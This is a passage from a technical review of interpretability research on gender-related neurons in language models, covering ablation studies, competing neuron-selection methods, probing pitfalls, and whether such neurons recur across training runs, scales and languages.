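A more favourable reading of Veloso and Schütze's Llama result is that switching off the neurons affected stereotyped prompts more than factual ones. The share of the expected word fell by about 21 points on stereotyped prompts and by about 12 on factual ones. With only 10 neurons off, the drops were 4.07 and 1.37 points. Someone who cared a great deal about stereotypes might accept the loss on factual prompts, or look for a smaller set of neurons with a better trade-off.

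The advantage is smaller in Olmo. Switching off 10 neurons reduced the stereotype by 7.37 points and the fact by 4.55. Switching off 50 reduced them by nearly equal amounts, 7.40 and 7.27 points.

Even in Llama, the advantage depends on how one treats the neutral word. Most of the probability that the stereotyped word lost went to "they" or "person", and the opposite-gender word also became less likely. On stereotyped prompts, the expected word went from 2.3 to 2.0 times as likely as the opposite one. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. These are ratios of averages, so they are approximate, but they suggest that if only the two gendered words are compared, most of the stereotype remained while the odds in favour of the factually correct word fell by about half.

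A shift to the neutral word may mean that the model has stopped guessing a nurse's gender, which would be welcome, but it could also be a sign of damage. For example, "The nurse is nice, isn't they" is ungrammatical, and "person" doesn't answer a question about someone's gender.

A second benchmark, DiFair, supports the less favourable reading. It uses sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some with cues to a person's gender and some without. With 50 neurons switched off, the gap in Llama between the most likely male word and the most likely female word shrank from 6.48 to 2.23 points without cues, and from 45.57 to 15.30 points with them. Both gaps shrank by about two-thirds in Llama and by roughly half in Olmo. One would expect this if the neurons make the model more likely to use gendered words in general, whatever the reason.

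The overlap between the selected neurons supports the same conclusion. Veloso and Schütze listed the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each type of prompt. In Llama, gender questions that rely on stereotypes, such as "The gender of the nurse is?", share 57 of the 100 with the same questions about a sister, but only 9 with stereotype prompts that ask for "he" or "she". Which neurons score highest therefore depends much more on the word the model has to produce than on whether the evidence for it is a fact or a stereotype. A neuron late in the network that promotes "female" may be unable to distinguish facts from stereotypes.

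### Controls and a different kind of ablation

In an appendix, Veloso and Schütze report switching off 50 random neurons in Llama. The expected word's share was then 67.68 on stereotyped prompts and 91.50 on factual ones, a change of at most 0.02 points. So the damage depends on which 50 neurons are switched off, but the selected ones may still matter for much more than gender, as neuron 7003 does in Llama-7B.

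Some of the neurons Veloso and Schütze selected seem to have other functions. In Olmo, they switched off the top five neurons for stereotyped pronoun prompts and looked at the ten most likely next words on each prompt. The number of personal pronouns in these lists fell from 308 to 130, while basic verb forms rose from 232 to 344. In Llama, one neuron that scored highly on all the pronoun tasks promotes "him" and its German equivalent "ihn" and suppresses "he". The promoted and suppressed words differ in grammatical case, not gender. The neuron still counts as interpretable under their criterion, which requires only that a gendered word appear among the ten words a neuron promotes most or the ten it suppresses most.

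They also repeated the ablation with each neuron set to its average value instead of zero:

| Model and prompts | Expected word, no change | 50 neurons at zero | 50 neurons at their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 67.66 | 47.03 | 61.52 |
| Llama, factual | 91.49 | 79.86 | 88.20 |
| Olmo, stereotyped | 63.66 | 56.26 | 49.77 |
| Olmo, factual | 90.07 | 82.80 | 57.53 |

In Llama, the drops were about 30% as large as when the neurons were set to zero. Much of the original effect therefore came from removing the neurons' usual level of activity rather than their response to particular words. The stereotype still lost about twice as many points as the fact.

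In Olmo, setting the neurons to their average did far more harm than setting them to zero. The fact lost 32.54 points and the stereotype lost 13.90. The damage also went beyond gender, as the share of the nonsensical word on StereoSet rose from 7.82 to 20.51. The cause may be a neuron like those in Llama-7B, with a huge activation at the start of the text and little afterwards, so that its average would be much too high for every other position. Apple lists four super weights for one version of Olmo 7B, so the model family has unusual neurons, but Veloso and Schütze don't examine whether any of them was in their set.

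They also looked for neurons that matter only for stereotypes. From the neurons selected on stereotyped gender questions, they kept those that no other type of prompt had selected, and switched off the top 50 of these in Llama. The stereotyped word's share rose slightly, from 67.67 to 67.96, and no prediction changed. So this method found no separate group of neurons that produces the stereotype. The test is somewhat biased against finding such a group, though, because excluding every shared neuron also excludes most of the strongest ones. It would also miss a stereotype spread thinly over thousands of neurons.

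### Whether facts and stereotypes can be separated

Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled", citing evidence from circuits as well as neurons. For each type of prompt, they searched for the smallest circuit that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama, the circuit for stereotyped gender questions reproduced 100% of the behaviour on factual prompts such as "She identifies as", compared with 91% for the circuit found from those factual prompts. But these circuits contain at least 10,000 connections, many of which may simply help the model understand the question and produce an answer. It would help to know how well a circuit for an unrelated question in the same format does on the gender prompts.

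Veloso and Schütze make a strong case against simply switching off high-scoring neurons, but a weaker one against more careful ways of choosing them. Liu and colleagues had already found that plain integrated gradients selects neurons that BERT needs for basic language, and that scoring the gap between two words largely avoids this. Veloso and Schütze used the plain version and didn't run GKnow with the neurons chosen by Liu and colleagues' or Yu and Ananiadou's methods switched off. Switching off those neurons might remove less of a model's knowledge of factual gender, or the loss might not have been measured.

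Facts and stereotypes could also share every neuron but lie along different directions, so that one could be removed without the other. Suppose two neurons take the values (1, 1) after "sister" and (1, −1) after "nurse", and the model computes factual gender from their sum and the stereotype from their difference. Setting either neuron to zero would halve both the factual signal for "sister" and the stereotype signal for "nurse". Removing only the direction (1, −1) would leave "sister" unchanged and reduce "nurse" to (0, 0).

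Veloso and Schütze cite earlier methods that aim to remove the stereotypical gender signal while keeping the factual one. Limisiewicz and Mareček do this with probes, and Kaneko and Bollegala do it by mapping word embeddings into a new space. Such methods can work only where the model still represents the two signals differently. If Llama has already converted "nurse" into the same "female" signal as "sister" by the later layers, an edit there can't remove one without the other. The edit would have to come earlier, where the model processes the word "nurse". GKnow could test this directly, but Veloso and Schütze apply it only to neuron ablation.

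## How the choice of selection method changes which gender neurons are found

The teams that looked for gender neurons in Llama used different scoring methods, such as integrated gradients, on different sentences, so any differences between the neurons they found could come from the method or the text. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) compares three selection methods on the same sentences, so the text cannot explain differences between the neurons each method selects. The researchers looked for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba.

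The larger of the two datasets, InclusiveGender, has 8,600 sentences of each kind. GPT-4o wrote each one around a gender term and a matching pronoun, as in "The ad-man said he revised his campaign proposal". The smaller dataset, GCGender, has 4,176 sentences in total, about people described with stereotypically male or female adjectives. In both, the label depends mainly on words like "he" and "woman", so the search targets factual gender more than stereotypes.

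### Three ways to select neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to find neurons that specialise in one language. LAPE scores each neuron by the entropy of how often its activation is above zero in each language. Researchers later used the entropy score to select emotion neurons in Llama. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but only those that are active often enough in at least one language, which in Llama 2 70B meant on more than 51.5% of tokens.

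LAPE works less well for concepts that differ more subtly than languages do. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) applied it to Democratic and Republican political text in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* and found that nearly 95% of the selected neurons were the same for both. Their own method, sNeuron-TST, ranks neurons by activation on each style, takes between 500 and 10,000 from the top of each list, and discards any that appear on both.

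This removes the overlap, but it can still select neurons that barely distinguish the two styles. With a cut-off of 4.95, a neuron whose activation averages 5.0 on feminine text and 4.9 on masculine text counts as feminine. A neuron that averages 1.0 on feminine text and 0 on masculine text makes neither list, even though its averages differ more. Lai and colleagues' results on sentiment are also modest. When they asked Llama 3 8B to turn negative reviews into positive ones, it succeeded 48.0% of the time with LAPE's "negative" neurons switched off, 51.7% once they had removed the overlap, and 52.8% with every neuron left on.

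You and colleagues' own method compares each gender $g$ with the other two together, using an exclusivity score built from three measures:

$$d = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_{\neg g}}{1-p_{\neg g}}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{|\mu_{\neg g}| + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $p$ is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. The subscript $\neg g$ stands for the other two genders, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $d$ is the gap between the averages relative to the spread, $\Delta$ compares how often the neuron is active for gender $g$ and for the other two, and $r$ is the gap as a proportion of the other genders' average. You et al. put the three measures on a common scale, combine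 them into one score, and assign the neuron to the gender with the highest score. By default, they also require $d$ to be at least 0.5, $\Delta$ at least 0.7 and $p_g$ at least 0.08.

One method could select a neuron as feminine that the other two would miss. For example, a neuron might average 0.35 on feminine sentences and 0.10 on the others, with a variance of 0.16 in both cases, and be active on 40% of tokens in feminine sentences and 20% in the others. Then $d$ is 0.25/0.4, or about 0.63, $\Delta$ is about 0.98 and $r$ is 2.5, so the neuron passes all the cut-offs. But its entropy under LAPE is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three categories, and its 40% activation rate would be too low for a cut-off like the one in Llama 2 70B. Its average of 0.35 may also be too small for sNeuron-TST's list.

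The exclusivity score can also miss neurons that respond to a single word, because You and colleagues compute it over all the tokens in a sentence. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "she" and otherwise stays near zero, slightly above it half the time. In a sentence of 19 tokens with one "she", it's above zero on about 52.6% of tokens, against 50% in other sentences. That gives a $\Delta$ of only 0.11, so the method would reject the neuron even though it detects "she" reliably. To pass, a neuron has to behave differently on many tokens of a feminine sentence.

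### Where the neurons are

| Model and dataset | Method | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layers 26 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, InclusiveGender | Exclusivity score | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama, InclusiveGender | LAPE | 35.2% | 31.4% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama, GCGender | Exclusivity score | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama, GCGender | LAPE | 40.4% | 27.1% | 14.6% | 17.9% |
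| Qwen, InclusiveGender | Exclusivity score | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, InclusiveGender | LAPE | 37.8% | 28.6% | 21.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen, GCGender | Exclusivity score | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen, GCGender | LAPE | 32.4% | 22.8% | 41.9% | 2.8% |

You et al. conclude that gender neurons are concentrated in the early layers and that the other methods tend to find later ones. The difference is large in Qwen, but the Llama results support the conclusion much less. On GCGender, the exclusivity score and LAPE find almost the same share of Llama's gender neurons in the first six layers, but the exclusivity score finds far more in the last six, 42.5% against LAPE's 17.9%.

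The number of neurons selected also depends heavily on the text. On GCGender, the exclusivity score selected very few neurons in Llama, and the percentages in the table are consistent with a total of 73. It selected far more neurons in Qwen on the same sentences, and most of those neurons were feminine. Because Llama's set is so small, adding or removing a dozen neurons would noticeably change the layer shares.

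The layer shares for sNeuron-TST are not evidence about either model, because You and colleagues' version takes a fixed number of neurons from each layer. Lai and colleagues' original seems to have had no such rule, since they found most style neurons in the last few layers. The published shares also don't fit the rule. A fixed number per layer would put about 19% of Llama's selected neurons in the first six of its 32 layers, but the reported figure is 33.3%.

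LAPE may also have been at a disadvantage. In gated layers, Tang and colleagues apply LAPE to the gate value alone, whereas You and colleagues define activation as the product of the gate and the second value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this product is above zero about half the time in every language, so LAPE has little difference between languages to use when selecting neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE's language neurons were about five times less selective when chosen from the product instead of the gate. If You and colleagues also used the product for LAPE, their results partly reflect this change in the definition of activation.

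Other comparisons suggest that the depth of the selected neurons can depend on the method. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and found that methods based on a neuron's contribution to the output tend to select neurons in early and middle layers, while some methods based on weight size tend to select neurons in late ones. A cluster of neurons in the early layers is therefore weak evidence about where a model handles gender, unless several kinds of method find it. You and colleagues also don't report how many individual neurons their three methods have in common, and two methods could select the same proportion of neurons from each layer without selecting any of the same neurons.

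### Keeping one gender's neurons and switching off the rest

You and colleagues test how the neurons affect output by asking the model to rewrite a sentence in, for example, a feminine form. While it writes, they switch off the masculine and neutral neurons and leave the feminine ones on, which they call "keep-only" masking. They then count words from lists of 127 feminine, 139 masculine and 112 neutral terms. If the neurons were selected well, the feminine share of the words should hold steady or rise, and the other two shares should fall.

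These are the results on InclusiveGender when the target was feminine. The average length follows from the other two columns:

| Model and neurons masked | Feminine words per response | Share of all words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 2.10 | 7.98% | 26.3 |
| Qwen, exclusivity score | 2.18 | 8.15% | 26.7 |
| Qwen, LAPE | 1.75 | 3.98% | 44.0 |
| Qwen, sNeuron-TST | 2.27 | 4.18% | 54.3 |
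| Llama, none | 1.10 | 7.55% | 14.6 |
| Llama, exclusivity score | 1.22 | 8.44% | 14.5 |
| Llama, LAPE | 1.03 | 7.36% | 14.0 |

The feminine share rose by 0.17 points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama with the exclusivity score, but fell by 4.00 and 0.19 points, respectively, with LAPE. You et al. take this as evidence that their method gives more precise control.

The 4-point drop is mostly due to longer responses. With LAPE's neurons masked, Qwen wrote 44 words instead of 26, and the number of feminine words fell only from 2.10 to 1.75. With sNeuron-TST's masked, Qwen wrote more feminine words, but their share nearly halved because the responses were twice as long. The masks seem to have made Qwen worse at stopping once it had rewritten the sentence, but it could still write in the feminine.

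At least one of the published successes is also a mistake. When You and colleagues kept only Llama's masculine neurons on InclusiveGender and asked for masculine text, they reported that the feminine share fell by 0.65 points, but their full results show that it rose from 0.89% to 1.54%.

### Precise control or neurons that matter little

A gain of 0.17 points in Qwen amounts to one extra feminine word in about every 12 responses. The mask may be removing a few stray masculine or neutral words and leaving everything else alone, or the masked neurons may hardly matter. The test can't easily distinguish the two, because a mask that did nothing would keep the target share steady and come close to passing. When You and colleagues kept Llama's neutral neurons on GCGender, all three shares changed by 0.00 points, which they count as the least leakage of any method.

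Their check of the cut-offs makes the smallest changes look like noise. They tried 14 combinations on GCGender with a feminine target. The change in the feminine share ranged from −0.22 to +0.08 points, and the share rose with only five of the combinations. The default combination gave +0.07. Its three figures are identical to those in the main results for Qwen, so You and colleagues apparently compared the settings on the same test sentences that they used to evaluate the method, which probably makes +0.07 somewhat too high.

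Masking random neurons would be a helpful control, but You and colleagues compare their results only with the unmasked model. Tang and colleagues included this control in their work on language neurons. GPT-4 rated Llama 2 70B's French answers 4.19 out of 10 normally, 4.22 with random neurons switched off and 2.50 with the French neurons switched off. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* has a stricter control, which changes as many random neurons as selected ones in every layer and moves them as far from their usual values. Changing the random neurons did about 1% as much damage. You and colleagues also don't match the number of neurons across methods, so one method may affect output more simply because it masks more neurons. LAPE's usual 1% would be about 4,590 neurons in Llama.

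Keep-only masking also leaves the target gender's neurons untouched. Any rise in the feminine share comes from switching off the masculine and neutral neurons, so it doesn't show that the model needs its feminine neurons. Switching off the feminine neurons and asking for feminine text would test this. You et al. describe running every mask with every request, but they report only the cases in which the mask and the request match.

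The human ratings are better evidence that the masks do something useful. Two graduate students rated about 200 rewrites with the exclusivity-score mask and 200 without, and they didn't know which were which:

| Question | Annotator | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target gender right? | 1 | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Is the target gender right? | 2 | 86.9% | 94.4% |
| Is the meaning preserved? | 1 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
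| Is the meaning preserved? | 2 | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Both annotators thought the mask improved the gender of the rewrites, by 13.6 and 7.5 points, and changes of that size are unlikely to be chance. These gains are compatible with the small shifts in word share, since one wrong pronoun can spoil a sentence. The unmasked model already got about 86% right, so there wasn't room for a large improvement.

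The first annotator accepted every masked rewrite as faithful to the original, while the second rejected about one in seven, twice as many as without the mask. You and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subjective judgement, but some of their examples support the stricter annotator. Asked to put "The chairwoman announced her decision to the board members" in masculine form, the masked model wrote "The man communicated his decision to the board", which drops the role of chair. The annotators rated no rewrites from LAPE, sNeuron-TST or a random mask, so the ratings can't show that the exclusivity score selects better neurons than any other method.

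### When a ranking reflects the probe

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top few and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this can mix up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. They ranked the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's hidden vectors in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by how much each coordinate improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations (the Gaussian probe), and by the difference between average activations, which needs no probe.

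They then separated the two factors by testing every ranking with both probes. They also tested each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly worst neurons first, and a random ranking. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender.

In slightly under half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe often scored higher because it was good at memorising which words had which label. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have thought its neurons contained information that the probe had learned itself.

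Antverg and Belinkov next tested whether the model uses the neurons. For Spanish grammatical gender, they shifted the top neurons from their average for one gender towards their average for the other and counted how often the model then predicted the same word in the other gender. These are the results for layer 2, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping:

| Ranking | Neurons shifted | Same word, other gender |
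|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 50 | 37% |
| Linear probe | 50 | 29% |
| Gaussian probe | 80 | 25% |

The ranking by averages usually came last in the probing tests, yet it was the best at finding neurons that change the output. However, the intervention was forceful, moving the top-ranked neuron by eight times the gap between the two averages, and 49% of the predictions came out wrong, including the 37% that changed gender.

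When Antverg and Belinkov set the same 50 neurons to zero, they got no changes of gender and only 1% errors. A small effect from zeroing neurons doesn't prove that they are unimportant, because the model may compensate for their absence but still respond when their values are shifted. The small effects in You et al. could be misleading for the same reason. Shifting the feminine neurons towards their masculine average would be a more sensitive test.

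### How far ranking methods agree

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that probe accuracy is a poor measure of how well a selection method works. They trained a linear classifier to recognise parts of speech from 100 of the 768 coordinates in a BERT layer. The classifier scored 92% with random coordinates and 95% to 98% with coordinates chosen by ranking methods.

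They therefore compared six ranking methods by how much their top 10 to 50 neurons overlap. The highest overlap was 66%, between the difference in averages and a linear probe with both L1 and L2 penalties. A probe with only an L2 penalty shared at most 29% of its neurons with any other method, and the Gaussian probe overlapped with hardly any of them. Random selections overlapped by less than 3%, so the methods do share more neurons than chance would produce, but switching from one reasonable method to another can still change most of the list.

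Methods can agree and still be wrong if they share the same mistakes. Three of the six are linear probes that differ only in their penalty, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the result. All six look for neurons that carry information about a concept, but none checks whether the model uses that information. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scoring methods on a million prompts, and their results favour combining a neuron's activation with how sensitive the model's prediction is to that activation. LAPE, sNeuron-TST and the exclusivity score use only activations.

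Some causal evidence suggests that agreement between methods is useful. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares LAPE with a newer method that uses the whole range of a neuron's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 language neurons and the newer method selected 2,972, but only 989 were on both lists. Changing those 989 did about 200 times as much damage to the target language as to the others. The ratio was 75 for neurons that only the newer method selected and 5 for those that only LAPE selected.

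## Whether the same neurons reappear in other training runs and languages

Even if two selection methods agree on a gender neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a second copy trained from a different random start might not have one. Training a second copy is too expensive for most researchers, so most evidence on recurrence comes from smaller models. The sentiment neuron reappeared in retrained copies of the 2017 review model, but the teams that found it identified it only by its accuracy on sentiment.

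### Matching neurons by their activations

Dalvi and colleagues also used a stricter test than accuracy. They ran the same text through two models, correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, and matched each neuron to the one with the highest correlation. Even a fairly high correlation allows considerable disagreement. Suppose two neurons are simply on or off, each fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and 60 of those tokens are the same. Their correlation is about 0.6, although 40 of the 100 tokens that activate each neuron don't activate the other.

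In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same neurons reappear in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting weights. They used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they found the best match in each of the other four.

They also needed a baseline. With 100 million tokens, two unrelated neurons would almost never correlate by luck, but many neurons respond partly to the same common things, such as punctuation. The best of nearly 100,000 candidates might therefore correlate fairly well without being a real counterpart. So they also replaced each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of its neurons, and found the best match among those. The excess correlation of a neuron is the difference between these two correlations,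 written $\rho$ here, averaged over the four other copies:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\rho^{\text{best neuron}}_m - \rho^{\text{best mixture}}_m\right)$$

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met it, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

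These figures are low for models with the same design and training data, where matching neurons should be easiest to find. But the test would miss a gender direction that recurs in all of the models without any matching neurons.

### Families of universal neurons

The universal neurons usually turned out to be easy to interpret. They rarely fire, but sometimes fire very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to a single thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families, using several hundred automated tests as well as inspection by hand:

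| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | a single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | the token just before, for example one with a comma |
| Position | how far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medicine or places in Japan |

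None of these families is about gender or sentiment. That is only weak evidence against universal gender neurons, because a neuron that fired only on "she" would count as a unigram neuron. The tests relied on properties of tokens, grammatical labels, topics and the source of each text, so they could not detect sentiment directly. Gurnee and colleagues say they probably missed many interpretable neurons. They also grouped neurons in the later layers by the words those neurons promote or suppress. One group affects second-person pronouns such as "you", so a similar group for "he" and "she" would be unsurprising.

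"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" shows that universal neurons tend to be interpretable. Neither it nor the studies of gender neurons in GPT-2 and Llama tested whether interpretable neurons, such as those that track gender, tend to be universal. One could take the neurons with the largest effects on "he" and "she" in one copy of GPT-2 small, look up their excess correlations, and see whether more than 4% of them qualify as universal. The five copies are public, so this would be easy to do.

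Universal neurons often have near-duplicates within the same model. In GPT-2 medium, for example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If a universal gender neuron had duplicates, ablating it alone might have very little effect.

### Universal neurons during training and in larger models

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens. At the 0.5 threshold, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through and 5.71% three-quarters of the way through. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. Three-quarters of the way through, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6, so the "1 to 5%" range partly reflects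 the choice of threshold.

Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed GPT-2 small's predictions substantially, while doing the same to the other 95% or so of its feed-forward neurons changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, and the test would be worth repeating with equal numbers of universal and other neurons from each layer.

The most extensive recent study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond copies of one model and compares models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 30 billion parameters. It calls two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the paper's counts aren't comparable with Gurnee and colleagues'.

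The number of Rosetta neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. In a model with $N$ neurons, the number shared is roughly proportional to $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest models to the largest, $N$ rises about fiftyfold, from 40,000 to 2 million, so the number of shared neurons would rise by a factor of 7 to 15, and their fraction of the total would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the growth isn't a side effect of having more neurons to choose from.

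Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model based on superposition. In this model, only the features that most improve a network's predictions get a clean neuron, one that responds to little else. If the value of the $r$-th most useful feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, the number of features with a clean neuron grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. According to the model, separately trained networks share the clean neurons because the same features are useful to all of them, while each network mixes the remaining features in its own way.

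This account fits the sentiment neuron well, since sentiment is unusually useful for predicting product reviews. It also suggests that a gender neuron will recur only if gender is useful enough compared with everything else in the training text. Gender is plausibly that useful, because English uses "he" and "she" constantly. But Dravid and colleagues sorted the texts that activate neurons by type, such as code, mathematics and conversation, which doesn't show whether any of the neurons track gender.

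Their most striking example is a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They used its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 of 0.98. A neuron outside the shared population that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This is excellent evidence that one neuron in a large language model can be enough to identify a concept, but the comparison covers only one hand-picked pair of neurons. A programming language also has distinctive keywords and punctuation, which may make it easier to detect than a nurse's gender.

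### Changing gender in a translation

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) used agreement between models to find important neurons six years before Gurnee and colleagues did. Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. Each model had 500 neurons in the top layer of its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

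In one of their rankings, a neuron's score is its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary in an LSTM. When they set the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero in an English–Spanish model, its BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality, out of 100) fell by 15 to 20 points. Setting the 50 lowest-ranked to zero lowered it by only 2 or 3 points. So neurons that recur tend to matter more to the model's performance, although many of the top ones track simple features such as a word's position in the sentence.

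Bau and colleagues also looked for matches to a tense neuron from one English–Arabic model in the other models. Its best match had a correlation of 0.66 in another Arabic model, −0.69 in a French one and −0.51 in a Chinese one, but only −0.33 in the models that reproduce English. They suggest that an encoder learns tense because translation requires it. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, which would fit the weaker match in the Chinese model. By the same reasoning, a gender neuron might form in a model that translates into Spanish but not in one that translates into Chinese.

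They then tried to control the translation. For this they chose neurons with a classifier that predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word, so these neurons weren't selected for recurring. They moved the activations from their average for one value, such as masculine, towards and beyond their average for the other. These are the best success rates for translation into Spanish:

| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
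|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing more neurons didn't help with gender. Bau and colleagues suspect that the models spread gender and number over more neurons than tense. That may be true, but the gender test is also harder regardless of how the neurons encode gender, because the gender in question is mostly grammatical.

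Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, masculine or feminine, and its articles and adjectives have to agree with it. *Parte*, meaning a party to an agreement, is feminine even if everyone involved is a man. A translator can change the tense of almost any verb by changing its form, but most nouns have only one gender, so changing the gender means finding another noun. In one of Bau and colleagues' examples, the translation of "the interested parties" changed from the feminine *las partes* to the masculine *los partidos*, which normally means political parties. Where Spanish has no suitable synonym of the other gender, even a perfect gender neuron couldn't change the gender without making the translation worse.

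Bau and colleagues hoped such control could reduce bias, such as the use of "he" when translating a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a doctor. Their 21% success rate is poor evidence on whether it could, because a model might easily switch *el doctor* to *la doctora* but have no way to make *parte* masculine. A separate success rate for words about people would have been much more informative.

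### Units that carry gender through a sentence

Agreement is a better test of grammatical gender than translation, because the noun stays fixed and only the adjective has to match it. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested agreement in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 1,300 units and was trained on Wikipedia. In one test sentence, "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the model has to assign a higher probability to the masculine *basso* than to the feminine *bassa*, despite the feminine noun in between.

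They set each unit to zero in turn, ranked the units by how much performance fell, and then removed the top-ranked ones together. When the two nouns had different genders, removing a single unit sharply reduced performance on average. Removing three brought it close to the chance level of 0.5, at 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones. The result was consistent across all 20 models. In the model they examined most closely, the top unit held the subject's gender until the adjective, even with a noun of the other gender in between.

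These are some of the best results on recurrence for gender, because they are causal and cover 20 training runs. Each run produced a few units with the same function, but Lakretz and colleagues didn't correlate the activations of gender units in different runs, so the results don't show that the units match in detail.

The number of units is close to what De Cao and colleagues needed to reverse "he" and "she" in an English LSTM of the same size. The two findings may still differ, because grammar and meaning coincide in the Italian sentence quoted above. The boy is male and *ragazzo* is masculine, so a unit that tracks either one would pass the test.

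In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) come closer to separating them because some of their French test sentences are about objects. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), *robe* is feminine and *sac* is masculine, but neither noun refers to a person. They trained eight LSTMs from different random starts, again with 1,300 units each, and removed each unit in turn. In the test sentences, up to 11 words separate the noun from the adjective or participle that must agree with it.

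Their table lists one to three critical units in each model, though their abstract says up to five. In some sentences with an interfering noun, removing one such unit lowered performance by over 40%. They flagged any unit whose removal lowered accuracy by more than three standard deviations. One or two of the 1,300 units might pass that test by chance, but chance wouldn't produce drops this large or flag the same few units in one type of sentence after another, as happened in the model they describe in detail.

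The eight models don't all use the same arrangement of units to track gender. In three, one unit matters for the gender of singular nouns and another for that of plural nouns. In three others, a single unit handles both. The remaining two have other arrangements, and in one of these a unit that seems to track sentence structure is also critical. A researcher who labelled a "plural gender" unit in one model could therefore find no such unit in another, even if the second model handles gender just as well.

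Removing these units harmed agreement with feminine nouns much more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default and that the models may encode it redundantly or diffusely. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't need to store masculine gender at all. If a unit stays near zero after a masculine noun and rises after a feminine one, setting it to zero makes every noun look masculine. The model would then get all the feminine adjectives wrong but all the masculine ones right, even if it had lost all information about gender.

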